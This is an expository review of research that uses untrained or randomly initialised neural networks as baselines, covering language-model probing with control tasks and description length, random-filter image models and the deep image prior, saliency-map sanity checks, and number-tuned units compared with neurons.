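Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, looked at individual words instead of whole sentences. They trained LSTMs on up to 63 million sentences, then trained probes to predict each word's part of speech (45 possible tags) and CCG supertag (1,327 possible tags) from the vector at that word. A CCG supertag is a detailed label for how a word combines with its neighbours. Their untrained LSTMs had random embeddings as well as random layers.

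They also trained the probe on different amounts of labelled text, from the full training set of roughly 40,000 sentences down to 1% of it. For comparison, they used a lookup table that gives every word its most frequent tag. The table below shows the accuracy (in %) for the best layer of the untrained LSTMs and of a bidirectional language model trained on all 63 million sentences.

| Share of probe training data | Part of speech: lookup | Untrained | Trained | CCG: lookup | Untrained | Trained |
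|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 89.9 | 93.8 | 96.9 | 71.6 | 85.4 | 93.1 |
| 10% | 88.6 | 90.6 | 96.1 | 68.3 | 77.0 | 90.1 |
| 1% | 81.8 | 74.5 | 94.8 | 62.3 | 62.0 | 83.9 |

When the probe had all the data, training the LSTM raised part-of-speech accuracy by only 3 points. With 1% of the data, the gain was 20 points, and the untrained LSTM did worse than the lookup table. Zhang and Bowman suspected that, with enough examples, the probe memorises which tags go with which combinations of neighbouring words. It would be able to do this because a random layer keeps the identities of nearby words readable.

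Researchers trained probes to identify a neighbouring word from an LSTM's vector at a given position, choosing from about 1,000 candidates. The probes were more accurate on untrained LSTMs than on any trained one. Training therefore made neighbouring words harder to recover, even though it made grammatical tags easier to recover, so the trained LSTMs' better tagging cannot come from memorising neighbours alone.

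Training can also lower a probe's score without removing what the network has learned. LSTMs trained to reproduce their input sentence scored between 90.8% and 93.1% on part of speech when the probe was trained on all the data, which was below the untrained LSTMs, but they scored several points above the untrained LSTMs when the probe was trained on 1% of it. Someone who saw only the full-data scores would wrongly conclude that this training had destroyed grammatical information.

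### Control tasks and selectivity

If probes can memorise, researchers need to know how much of a score comes from memorising. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this by giving the probe a task that it can only solve by memorising. They drew a random tag for each word in the vocabulary and assigned that tag to the word wherever it occurred. In real text, "run" is a verb in "they run" and a noun in "a long run". In the control task, it might be an adjective both times, and the only way to know that is to have seen "run" with that label before. They then defined

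selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

The experiment used ELMo, a 2018 language model with two bidirectional LSTM layers on top of embeddings computed from each word's spelling. A linear probe on the first layer got 97.2% of real tags and 71.2% of control tags right, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units got 97.3% and 92.8% right, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The larger probe is only 0.1 points more accurate on the real task, but it can memorise far more.

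Hewitt and Liang also tried to make the larger probe less able to memorise. Dropout, a popular method that switches off random units during training, did not reliably help. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units did help, lowering control accuracy to 80.6% while accuracy on real tags was still 97.2%.

Hewitt and Liang then compared ELMo with an untrained LSTM running on ELMo's trained embeddings. A linear probe scored 96.3% on part of speech with the untrained LSTM and 96.6% with ELMo's second layer, so accuracy alone gives little evidence that the second layer learned anything about part of speech. Control accuracy was 75.7% on the untrained LSTM and 65.2% on ELMo's second layer, which gives selectivities of 20.6 and 31.4. Because word identity is harder to read from ELMo's second layer, they concluded that the probe must be using other information there, which the network had learned.

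Selectivity catches probes that memorise but, like any control that only changes the labels, it doesn't show whether the network learned the property in training. The untrained LSTM had a selectivity of 20.6. Barez and colleagues take high selectivity to mean that the representation genuinely encodes the property. That may be true, but an untrained network can encode it too, so researchers also need an untrained network's selectivity to make a claim about learning.

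Low selectivity can also mislead, because the activations can be used to predict the control labels: they identify the word, and the word determines its label. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probing method that uses prompts instead of a separate classifier. The method scored 74.48% on a part-of-speech control task, only 19.80 points below its score on real tags. By selectivity, it was the worst of the probes compared, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

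Giving each word a random label only guards against memorising words, so other shortcuts need other controls. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) studies probes that predict whether transplanting a hidden state from a model's step-by-step reasoning will lead to the right answer. Transplanting earlier states succeeds more often, so a probe could score well by detecting a state's position. One control gives every state at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes beat the shuffled control on AUROC, a ranking score where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The average margin was 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

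### Description length

Zhang and Bowman trained the probe on less data and Hewitt and Liang used a smaller probe, and both changes made the differences between networks clearer. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, explained why and replaced accuracy with a measure that accounts for both probe size and the amount of training data. Their measure is the minimum number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. The message can be short if the labels follow a simple pattern in the activations.

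In the version called online coding, Alice sends the labels in blocks. She sends the first block without any help, at log₂ *K* bits per label for *K* possible labels. Both of them then train the same probe on that block and use its predictions to compress the next one, then retrain on everything sent so far, and so on. The total length is

*L* = *t*₁ log₂ *K* − Σ log₂ *p*ᵢ(labels in block *i* + 1 | activations),

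where *t*₁ is the number of labels in the first block and *p*ᵢ is the probe trained on the first *i* blocks. A label to which the probe gives probability *p* costs −log₂ *p* bits, so confident correct predictions are cheap.

For example, take 1,000 labels with two possible values, and suppose that encoding each of the first 100 takes 1 bit. If the probe then gives every correct label a probability of 0.9, each of the remaining 900 takes 0.152 bits, for a total of 237 bits. Suppose that with a different network, the probe gives correct labels a probability of only 0.6 until it has been trained on 500 of them, and 0.9 after that. The total is then 471 bits. The final accuracy is the same for both networks, but the description length is about twice as long for the one whose pattern takes more examples to learn.

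Voita and Titov applied this to ELMo, using Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech task and a low-selectivity probe with two hidden layers. Sending the tags without a probe would take about 5,100 kilobits.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags (%) | Accuracy, control tags (%) | Length, real tags (kilobits) | Length, control tags (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
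| First LSTM layer | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| Second LSTM layer | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

In the second LSTM layer, the two accuracies differ by 8 points, but the control tags take more than six times as many bits to send as the real tags. In the embeddings, selectivity is negative because control tags depend only on the word, while some real tags depend on context, which embeddings do not contain. The real tags still take far fewer bits to send, because similar words tend to have the same tag, a pattern that the probe can learn from fewer examples but that selectivity does not capture.

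The other version, variational coding, sends the probe's weights explicitly and counts them toward the description length. Weights that need little precision take fewer bits, so the description length reflects how complicated the probe has to be. On the first LSTM layer, this gave 85 kilobits for the real tags and 470 for the control tags, close to the online result. Voita and Titov also found that description lengths were stable across ten probe settings, while accuracies were not. The method is still used, for example in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026).

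Description length measures how easily a probe can learn a property from a network's activations. A short description length for a trained network doesn't show that training made it short, so researchers would have to measure an untrained network too. Zhang and Bowman's results suggest that the untrained network's description length would be longer, because a probe on it predicts badly after training on 1% of the data, so the labels in the early blocks would take more bits to encode.

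### Comparison with random embeddings

Ravichander and colleagues' experiment on tense showed that much of what a probe finds in later layers can come from the trained embeddings. Comparison with randomly initialized embeddings can detect these inherited properties, but it does not show what the layers above the embeddings contribute. It is also not a comparison with an untrained network, because the researchers still trained the encoders and embeddings on the inference task.

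Probe accuracy is also weak evidence that an encoder uses a property. Probes scored about the same whether or not the encoder's task required the property, even when the embeddings were randomly initialized.

The outcome also depends on how much data the probe gets. In Zhang and Bowman's experiments, a probe on the embeddings alone, given all the data, scored 90.6% on part of speech with trained embeddings and 90.2% with random ones, because with enough examples it learns each word's usual tag from either. With 1% of the data, it scored 89.7% with trained embeddings and at most 79.5% with random ones, because only trained embeddings help with words the probe has not seen.

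By those numbers, about half of the 20-point gain for part of speech with 1% of the data already appears in the embeddings. For CCG supertags, the trained embeddings scored only 67.5%, while the trained LSTM's best layer scored 83.9%, so most of the gain on that task comes from the layers that combine words.

### Re-testing BERT against 100 random copies

The experiments described so far compared a trained network with one or a few random ones. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, first released in December 2025 and later revised, turns this comparison into a significance test by counting how many of 100 random re-initialisations of BERT match the trained model.

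For sentiment, the researchers averaged each layer's activations over each of 1,000 sentences from film reviews and trained linear probes to tell positive from negative. They used ten-fold cross-validation, which trains the probe on nine tenths of the sentences, tests it on the rest, and repeats until every sentence has been tested. Probes on every layer of the trained model beat guessing by a wide margin, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random copies. The later layers showed a clear upward trend relative to the random copies.

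The researchers trained a part-of-speech probe on each layer's word vectors from 500 sentences. Accuracy peaked in the middle layers, as earlier studies had found, and only those layers beat the random copies. Their advantage over the random copies was much smaller than their advantage over always guessing the most frequent tag.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cautions that the other layers may still contain part-of-speech information. Much of this information is available from the token embeddings and remains after they pass through random layers. The test measures what the trained model adds beyond this baseline, so a layer can contain plenty of grammatical information and still fail.

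Each sentiment probe had 900 training sentences and 768 activations per sentence, and by Cover's count almost any labelling of that many points is separable. The probe could therefore fit the training labels on either network, so the test may have been too weak to detect a moderate difference between them. Trained word vectors added 8.6 points in Wieting and Kiela's film-review results, which suggests that training contributes something. The re-test shows that probe accuracy above 50% isn't evidence that BERT learned sentiment, but it doesn't show that BERT failed to learn it.

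### Which early claims survive

A probe's ability to read tense or sentiment from a layer is now weak evidence that the layer learned it. Some claims about where networks store grammar have also weakened. Earlier work on translation networks found that probes predicted part of speech better from the first LSTM layer than from the second. Zhang and Bowman found the same order in untrained LSTMs, with 93.7% accuracy from the first layer and 90.5% from the second, so the pattern may not reflect anything the network learned.

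Claims about how words combine are better supported. In the CCG result, the margin is 8 points when the probe has all the data and 22 when it has 1%. Hewitt and Liang tested dependency trees, which link each word to the word it depends on, such as an object to its verb. A simple probe found the correct link for 89.7% of words using ELMo's first layer and 79.9% using the untrained LSTM. On the untrained LSTM, the probe did better on the control task than on the real one.

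Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, looked for whole trees. Their probe learns a matrix *B* such that, for the vectors *h*ᵢ and *h*ⱼ of two words,

‖*B*(*h*ᵢ − *h*ⱼ)‖² ≈ the number of links between the two words in the tree.

After the first matrix transforms the word vectors, connecting the closest words approximately reproduces the tree a linguist would draw. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, Hewitt's plain-language account, illustrates this. A second matrix approximately recovers each word's depth in the tree.

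Hewitt and Manning reported that word vectors from ELMo and BERT can be linearly transformed so that the distances between them approximate distances in the sentence's parse tree. They found no such transformation for their baselines, which included an untrained LSTM on ELMo's embeddings. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites the same study as evidence that probes recover a surprising amount from random networks. These claims are compatible because an untrained LSTM may recover many of the parse tree's links and still score far below the trained models.

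All of these results rely on trained probes, which might learn some of the grammar themselves. *Perturbed Masking* (2020) uses no trained probe. It builds dependency trees from how much BERT's vector for one word changes when another word is hidden. On short newspaper sentences, the trees from BERT linked 58.6% of words correctly, compared with 16.9% for a randomly initialised BERT. On a second collection, the scores were 41.7% and 10.2%.

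These are the largest margins over a random network in any of the experiments, but the random BERT is a weak baseline here. On the second collection, it scored far below a rule that links every word to the next one, and the trained BERT beat that rule only modestly. When the researchers ignored the direction of the links, the trained BERT's lead over the rule grew to 12.2 points. That lead is better evidence that BERT learned some syntax than its lead over the random network.

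## Untrained convolutional networks as image priors, texture generators and saliency tests

Computer-vision researchers encountered the same problem about ten years before the probing studies on language. In 2009 they found that random filters with a trained classifier on top recognised objects nearly as well as trained filters. Later groups used untrained networks to rebuild photographs, generate textures and repair damaged images. Others found that some heat maps meant to explain a classifier look much the same when the classifier's weights are random.

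### What convolution assumes about images

A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across an image. At each position it multiplies the weights by the pixels underneath and adds up the products. For a 3 × 3 filter *w* and a grey image *x*, the output at row *i* and column *j* is

(*w* ∗ *x*)ᵢⱼ = Σ *w*ₖₗ *x*ᵢ₊ₖ,ⱼ₊ₗ, summed over *k* and *l* from −1 to 1.

The outputs form a grid called a feature map. A layer usually has dozens or hundreds of filters, each with its own map. The filter uses the same weights at every position (weight sharing), so it needs only nine. A layer that connected every pixel of a 32 × 32 image to every point of a 32 × 32 map would need about a million weights. Many networks also use pooling, which combines neighbouring outputs by taking their average, maximum or sum of squares, so that shifting the image slightly changes the result very little.

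Whatever its weights, a convolutional network computes each output from nearby pixels only and responds to a pattern in the same way wherever it occurs. Networks that generate images also enlarge small grids into bigger ones, usually by interpolating between neighbouring values, which favours smooth pictures. Photographs are mostly smooth, with local structure that repeats, so the architecture suits them before any training. Researchers call such a built-in assumption a prior. A fully connected random layer has no comparable prior, and would work just as well if someone scrambled the pixels of every image in the same way.

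### Recognising objects with random filters

Jarrett, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2009), in *What Is the Best Multi-Stage Architecture for Object Recognition?*, compared random and trained filters on Caltech-101, which contains photographs of objects in about 100 categories, using 30 training images per category. Each network had two stages of filters, and they trained a classifier on its output whether the filters were random or trained. The table gives the accuracy (%) for different operations after the filters, as reproduced in the course slides *Neural networks*.

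| Operations after each set of filters | Random filters | Filters trained on the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute value, contrast normalisation, average pooling | 62.9 | 64.7 |
| Absolute value, average pooling | 33.7 | 59.5 |
| Contrast normalisation, max pooling | 37.6 | 60.0 |
| Contrast normalisation, average pooling | 19.6 | 31.0 |
| Average pooling only | 8.8 | 29.7 |

Training the filters added less than 2 points with the best architecture and between 11 and 26 points with the others, so its apparent benefit depended heavily on the architecture.

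The small gap also depended on having few labelled images. On NORB, a set of photographs of toys in five categories, random filters performed about as well as trained ones when there were few examples per category. With all 24,300 training images, the trained network reached 94.4% accuracy, while the random network's accuracy stayed much lower. But that random network was narrow, with 8 feature maps in the first stage and 24 in the second. Saxe, Koh and colleagues (2011), in *On Random Weights and Unsupervised Feature Learning*, used 48 random filters in a single stage and reached 95.2%, slightly above the trained network. The best method they listed scored 97.2%.

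Saxe and colleagues also worked out what a random filter detects. They considered a unit that applies a filter across a patch of the image, squares the results and adds them up. Any patch is a sum of gratings, which are regular stripes of a given width and direction. Convolution rescales each grating separately, so the unit's output is proportional to

Σ |*ŵ*(*v*)|² |*x̂*(*v*)|²,

where *v* runs over the gratings, and *ŵ*(*v*) and *x̂*(*v*) are the strengths of grating *v* in the filter and the patch. If the total strength of the patch, Σ |*x̂*(*v*)|², is fixed, the output is largest when all of it goes into the grating that is strongest in the filter. The unit therefore responds most to a pure grating, even if the filter itself looks like noise. Since the formula ignores where the stripes begin, the unit also tolerates small shifts.

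The result is exact if the filter wraps around the edges of the patch. Without wrapping, the best grating falls short of the maximum by an amount that shrinks as 1/*n* for an *n* × *n* patch. Jarrett and colleagues had already seen faint, noisy gratings when they searched numerically for the inputs that most activate units with random filters. These gratings resembled those for trained filters, so if a unit in a trained network responds most to stripes in one direction, that is poor evidence that it learned to do so.

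Saxe and colleagues measured how much convolution itself contributes by giving each position its own random filter instead of a shared one. Accuracy fell by 3.8 points on a reduced, greyscale version of NORB and by 1.5 points on a greyscale version of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. Both kinds of random network still did much better than a linear classifier on the raw pixels. Most of the gain over raw pixels therefore doesn't need weight sharing, as one would expect from the theory of random features.

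On greyscale CIFAR-10, accuracy was 28.2% with raw pixels, 53.2% with the best random network and 59.5% with the best trained network. These networks were shallow, and deep trained networks now do far better on CIFAR-10, so the small gain from training is weak evidence about deep networks. Saxe and colleagues recommended reporting the random-weight score alongside the trained one to separate the architecture's contribution from that of learning. They also used random networks to choose between architectures, since designs that did well untrained tended to do well after training. For one representative design on the greyscale images, using random weights cut the time needed to evaluate it from 28.1 hours to 1.0.

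### Rebuilding a photograph from random activations

Researchers can study what a layer represents by rebuilding an image from its activations. They start from noise and adjust the pixels until the layer's activations match those for the original photograph. *A Powerful Generative Model Using Random Weights for the Deep Image Representation* (He, Wang and Hopcroft, 2016) applied this method to VGG-19, an image classifier with 16 convolutional layers, using both trained and random weights. The method recovered a clear photograph from every convolutional layer when the weights were random, but rarely recovered even the outlines from the last pooling layer when they were trained.

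For each layer of their main random network, they drew several sets of weights and kept the set that best rebuilt one picture of a monkey, so the network was not entirely random. Networks without this selection also gave smaller reconstruction errors than the trained one, but the errors varied more.

He, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Randomness in Deconvolutional Networks for Visual Representation*, trained a decoder network to reconstruct images from another network's activations. For the image classifier VGG-16, the decoder made smaller errors when the classifier had random weights than when it was trained, and the difference grew with depth. For AlexNet, an older classifier, the errors hardly differed at the layer they compared. They suggest that training makes a classifier discard details that do not help it tell categories apart. Zhang and Bowman's probes gave a similar result for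 language, identifying neighbouring words more easily from untrained LSTMs than from trained ones.

The same researchers also tried a random decoder, so nothing in the chain had been trained. Outlines were still visible after the first three blocks of VGG, and very roughly after the fourth, but colour was lost. Some pictures came out as negatives, so they inverted the brightness of those before scoring them.

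In 2025, Thomas, Ramani and colleagues tested decoding more systematically in *Decoding Projections From Frozen Random Weights in Autoencoders*, using three datasets, six encoder output sizes and 28 ways of drawing the random weights. They found that random encoders capture the broad structure of an image and proposed them as baselines. These baselines are useful because a sharp reconstruction shows only that a layer has kept the details, and a well-trained classifier may give a worse picture than an untrained one.

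### Textures from random filters

A texture, such as gravel or brick, looks the same from place to place even though the individual stones or bricks differ. Gatys, Ecker and Bethge, in *Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (2015), described textures by how often pairs of features occur together in a trained VGG network. If *F*ᵢₘ is the activation of feature map *i* at position *m*, and there are *M* positions, the description is the Gram matrix

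*G*ᵢⱼ = (1/*M*) Σ *F*ᵢₘ *F*ⱼₘ, summed over all positions *m*.

Averaging over positions discards where features appear but keeps which ones tend to appear at the same place. To make a new image of gravel, one starts from noise and adjusts the pixels until its Gram matrix matches that of the original photograph.

Gatys and colleagues reported that texture synthesis did not work with random weights. Ustyuzhaninov, Brendel and colleagues (2016), in *Texture Synthesis Using Shallow Convolutional Networks with Random Filters*, got good textures from a single layer of random filters. They suspect that the optimiser in the earlier experiment stopped too soon, and they multiplied the loss by ten million to prevent this. Kun He and colleagues also succeeded with random weights, but they attribute the earlier failure to how that experiment weighted the layers. Under either explanation, the random-weight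 control failed for a reason unrelated to learning, which made training look more important than it was.

The best network in Ustyuzhaninov and colleagues' study had 1,024 random filters in eight sizes, from 3 × 3 to 55 × 55 pixels. Its textures often looked as good as those from the trained VGG and sometimes better, particularly for regular patterns such as brick walls and grids. Random filters also did at least as well as filters of the same size that the researchers derived from natural photographs. In a separate test, they cut ten patches from each of ten textures and compared the patches' Gram matrices. The matrices from the random networks separated patches of the same texture from patches of different ones about as clearly as VGG's did, whereas raw pixel values did not separate them at all. A later version of the paper, *What Does It Take to Generate Natural Textures?* (2017), concluded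 that texture generation does not require depth, pooling or training.

The random filters produced less varied samples, which stayed closer to the original photograph. In some deeper random networks, the procedure reproduced the original exactly. The number of statistics helps explain this. A Gram matrix for 1,024 features has 524,800 distinct entries, while a colour image of 300 × 300 pixels has only 270,000 values. Many of the entries overlap in what they measure, but matching all of them can still leave little room for a different image. Part of the apparent quality may therefore come from copying the original. He and colleagues also found that trained weights gave slightly better results on neatly arranged textures, whereas Ustyuzhaninov and colleagues found the opposite for regular patterns with their larger filters.

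### The deep image prior

In *Deep Image Prior*, the network starts out random but its weights then change. Ulyanov, Vedaldi and Lempitsky (2017) wanted to restore damaged images without learning from a collection of clean ones. They took an untrained convolutional generator, a network that turns a block of numbers into an image, and fitted it to the one damaged image:

*θ*\* = argmin *E*(*f*_θ(*z*); *x*₀), restored image = *f*_θ\*(*z*).

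Here *x*₀ is the damaged image, *z* is a fixed block of random numbers, *f*_θ is the generator with about two million weights *θ*, and *E* measures the mismatch. Gradient descent starts from random weights and updates them for a few thousand steps.

To remove noise, they minimised *E* = ‖*x* − *x*₀‖², where *x* is the generator's output and *x*₀ is the noisy image. A perfect fit would reproduce all the noise, so they stopped earlier, when the generator had reproduced most of the picture but little of the noise. With one heavily compressed photograph, the output was free of most compression artefacts after 2,400 steps, but the artefacts had returned after 50,000.

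To fill in missing pixels, a task called inpainting, they compared only the known ones:

*E* = ‖(*x* − *x*₀) ⊙ *m*‖²,

where the mask *m* is 1 for known pixels and 0 for missing ones, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. If the researchers had adjusted the pixels directly, the missing ones would have kept their starting values, because they do not affect *E*. But every filter acts on the whole image, so fitting the known pixels also changes the missing ones and fills the gap with texture like that around it. This works poorly when the gap needs knowledge of the world. A generator that has seen only a face without eyes has no way of knowing that eyes belong there.

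The next table gives the results as peak signal-to-noise ratios in decibels. Higher is better, and an increase of 3 decibels means about half the squared error.

| Task | Untrained generator | Other methods without training images | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing noise from 9 colour images | 29.22 (31.00 when averaging outputs over steps and two runs) | Non-local means 30.26; BM3D 31.42 | – |
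| Filling in half the pixels, mean of 11 images | 33.48 | Convolutional sparse coding 31.19 | – |
| Enlarging 4 times, Set5 images | 29.90 | Bicubic interpolation 28.43 | SRResNet 32.10 |
| Enlarging 4 times, Set14 images | 27.00 | Bicubic interpolation 26.05 | SRResNet 28.53 |

Only the enlargement tests include a trained network. Measured in decibels, the untrained generator achieved about 40% of the trained network's improvement over bicubic interpolation, a standard formula for enlarging images. Ulyanov and colleagues thought, however, that their pictures visually closed most of the gap between bicubic interpolation and the trained network.

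### Why the generator fits the picture before the noise

Ulyanov and colleagues fitted the generator to four targets: a photograph, the same photograph with added noise, the same photograph with its pixels shuffled, and pure noise. The generator fitted the first two quickly and the last two slowly. The shuffled photograph has the same pixel values as the original, so the difference in speed between those two must come from how the pixels are arranged.

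Heckel and Soltanolkotabi (2019), in *Denoising and Regularization via Exploiting the Structural Bias of Convolutional Generators*, explained the difference with a simplified generator. During gradient descent it behaves almost like a linear model, which fits each wave-like component of the image at its own rate. After *τ* steps with step size *η*, the fraction of component *i* still to be fitted is about

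(1 − *ησ*ᵢ²)^τ,

where *σ*ᵢ depends on the filters in the architecture. For common filters, *σ*ᵢ is large for broad, gradual variations and small for fine ones. For example, if *ησ*ᵢ² is 0.1 for a broad component and 0.001 for a fine one, then after 50 steps the generator has fitted 99.5% of the first and 5% of the second. Most of a photograph's energy is in broad components, while random noise is spread equally over all of them, so stopping after 50 steps keeps most of the photograph and little of the noise. If the true signal consists of the *p* lowest frequencies out of *n*, Heckel and Soltanolkotabi proved that the remaining error is at most a constant times *p*/*n* times the noise level.

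They traced the effect to filters that stay fixed during fitting, particularly the interpolation that enlarges one layer's grid for the next. Generators with only fixed filters fitted a picture much faster than they fitted noise. With trainable filters and no fixed interpolation, they fitted the picture only slightly faster, and the difference disappeared as the network grew. "Convolutional" is therefore too broad a description of the cause.

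Chakrabarty and Maji (2019), in *The Spectral Bias of the Deep Image Prior*, tracked the fitting process in encoder-decoder networks and also found that the networks fit low frequencies first. Stopping early therefore acts as a low-pass filter, which removes fine detail. Low-pass filtering can't fully explain the results, because simple low-pass filters blur edges and the deep image prior often keeps them sharp. Cheng, Gadelha and colleagues (2019), in *A Bayesian Perspective on the Deep Image Prior*, studied the network's output before fitting. With very many channels (feature maps per layer), random weights produce images from a stationary Gaussian process, where the correlation between two pixels depends only on their relative position. They also replaced the single best fit with an average over many plausible sets of weights, which improved the results and made early stopping unnecessary.

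All the specific content of the restored picture comes from the damaged image, through thousands of weight updates, and not from the initial random network. The architecture determines which content the generator fits first. The deep image prior is therefore evidence of a bias in the architecture, and it provides less evidence about the activations of a random network with fixed weights than the recognition and decoding experiments do.

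The image prior in an untrained network also affects the pictures that researchers use to study trained networks. Ulyanov and colleagues rebuilt images from the activations in a trained AlexNet's layers, either by adjusting pixels with a simple penalty on roughness or by fitting an untrained generator. For the deeper layers, adjusting pixels gave noisy images, while the generator gave images that were often still interpretable. Both methods used the same activations, so the extra clarity came from the generator.

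### Saliency maps and edge detectors

A saliency map is a heat map of the pixels that matter to a classifier. The simplest is the gradient ∂*S*/∂*x*, which measures how sensitive the score *S* for a class is to a small change in each pixel of the image *x*. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested whether saliency maps depend on what the classifier has learned.

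In their first test, they took Inception v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet (a large collection of labelled photographs), and replaced its weights with random numbers one block at a time. This cascading randomisation started at the output and worked back through 17 blocks until the whole network was random. After each step, they recomputed the saliency map and compared it with the original. They also randomised single layers and repeated the tests on smaller networks.

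| Method | How it makes the map | Effect of randomising the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Change in class score per change in pixel | Map changed |
| GradCAM | Weighted sum of the last convolutional layer's feature maps, with weights from the gradient | Map changed |
| Gradient × input | Gradient multiplied by the pixel values | Signs changed, but the object stayed visible |
| Integrated gradients | Average gradient between a blank image and the input, multiplied by their difference | Signs changed, but the object stayed visible |
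| Guided backpropagation | Gradient with negative values set to zero at each ReLU on the way back | Almost no change |
| Guided GradCAM | GradCAM multiplied by guided backpropagation | Almost no change |

The result partly depends on how similarity is measured. For integrated gradients and gradient × input, the rank correlation between the old and new maps dropped to around zero almost as soon as the top layers were random, but it stayed high when the researchers ignored the signs of the values. GradCAM's structural similarity was about as high as that of the two guided methods, even though Adebayo and colleagues say it passed.

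In their second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network does no better than guessing on new images. Its gradient and GradCAM maps differed substantially from those of a normally trained network. For handwritten digits, however, guided backpropagation still marked most of the digit as important, and the digit remained visible with integrated gradients and gradient × input.

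Multiplying the gradient by the input accounts for part of this. The background of a digit image is zero, so the product is zero there whatever the gradient is, and the digit's shape remains. Even a photograph stays recognisable when its pixels are multiplied by random numbers.

Edges can also appear without any multiplication. Adebayo and colleagues considered a network with one 3 × 3 filter *w*, followed by ReLU and a sum over all positions. Its gradient at pixel (*i*, *j*) is

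Σ *a*ᵢ₋ₖ,ⱼ₋ₗ *w*ₖₗ, summed over *k* and *l* from −1 to 1,

where *a* is 1 at positions where the filter's output is positive and 0 elsewhere. In an area of uniform brightness, the nine values of *a* are all the same, so neighbouring pixels get the same gradient. Near an edge, some are 1 and some are 0, and the gradient differs from its surroundings. The map therefore shows the outlines in the image for almost any filter.

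This derivation covers only one layer and can't explain why guided backpropagation kept the outlines in deep random networks while the plain gradient did not. To explain this difference, Adebayo and colleagues cite a theoretical analysis by Nie and colleagues, in which guided backpropagation partly reconstructs the input image. Guided GradCAM multiplies its map by this reconstruction, so it keeps the outlines too. Maps from the guided methods looked much like the output of an ordinary edge detector, which uses no classifier.

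### The dispute over the saliency tests

In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) objected that the outcome of these checks depends on the images. If a photograph contains one object on a plain background, a correct map for a trained network should mark the object. A random network may give a similar map because the picture contains nothing else to mark, so the similarity does not show that the saliency method ignores the weights.

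They therefore built images with two objects, for example a shape and a digit, and trained one network to name the shape and another to name the digit. The plain gradient and guided backpropagation both marked the object that determined the label, and both gave visibly different maps for a random network than for the trained ones. On these images, the test gives no reason to prefer one method over the other.

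This is good evidence that guided backpropagation can respond to what a network has learned. Adebayo and colleagues therefore went too far when they wrote that some methods are independent of the model, as did the 2024 review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* in repeating this about the guided methods. Still, in the original experiments on ordinary photographs, a guided map looked almost the same after every weight had been randomized, so a viewer could not have learned much about the weights from it.

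Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, repeated the tests and found that all the methods that leave the gradients unmodified passed, since they were sensitive to random weights. They also suggest that randomising a network makes its function less smooth and its gradients noisier. The added noise could change a map whether or not the original showed anything the network had learned. They found that results can depend on how one draws the random weights, although Adebayo and colleagues had got identical results from normal and uniform distributions.

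Researchers still use the tests. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extended them to networks that locate objects as well as name them. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied cascading randomisation to a new kind of image transformer and found that its maps changed a lot. The paper takes this to suggest that the marked regions are what the model sees. The test doesn't establish that, because a method that used the network's weights to generate random dots would also pass by producing a different map for every network.

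Adebayo and colleagues offered the tests as a way to rule out methods for particular jobs. Their example is a classifier that diagnoses patients from CT scans. If retraining the classifier on randomly assigned diagnoses leaves the saliency map unchanged, the method cannot explain how the scans relate to the diagnoses. It may still help find structures in the scan, as an edge detector would. Someone who wants to know whether the classifier relies on a tumour or on a mark left by the scanner could follow Yona and Greenfeld's design by putting both in the same image, training a separate network to detect each, and checking that the map highlights a different place for each network.

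## Untrained networks that match brain recordings

Neuroscientists use neural networks as models of the brain and test them in two main ways. They look for single units that respond to the same stimuli as single neurons, or they train a regression to predict brain recordings from a network's activations. Untrained networks do surprisingly well on both tests. Some researchers conclude that random wiring could give a brain some of its abilities before it learns anything, while others think the tests are too easy.

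### Units tuned to number

Some neurons in monkeys respond most to a particular number of objects, and less as the number moves away from it. In 2019, Nasr and colleagues reported similar units in a convolutional network trained only to recognise objects. Zhang and Wu (2020) describe and criticise the test in *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks*. The 336 test images showed 16 different numbers of dots, from 1 to 30, in three styles that controlled for the dots' size, density and shape, with seven images per combination. A unit counted as number-selective if its response differed significantly between numbers (p < 0.01) but showed no significant effect of style and no significant interaction between the two. Of the 37,632 units in the last convolutional layer, 9.6% qualified.

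When Zhang and Wu gave the same architecture random weights, 12.8% of its units qualified. These units' average responses also resembled those of the monkey neurons.

Researchers at the South Korean university KAIST treated a similar result as a discovery. In *Number-selective units can spontaneously arise in untrained deep neural networks*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2020) found number-tuned units in AlexNet after shuffling the trained weights within each convolutional layer, so the network was strictly re-randomised rather than untrained. Kim and colleagues published the full study in 2021. KAIST said it showed that innate abilities can emerge from random feedforward wiring without learning.

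Zhang and Wu concluded the opposite, that 336 images were too few for so many units. With 20 images per combination instead of seven, the share of number-selective units in the trained network fell to about 2%, and with 80 it fell to zero. The share in the untrained network also fell rapidly. In a network trained to name the number of dots, 68.4% of units were number-selective, and about 60% still were with 100 images per combination.

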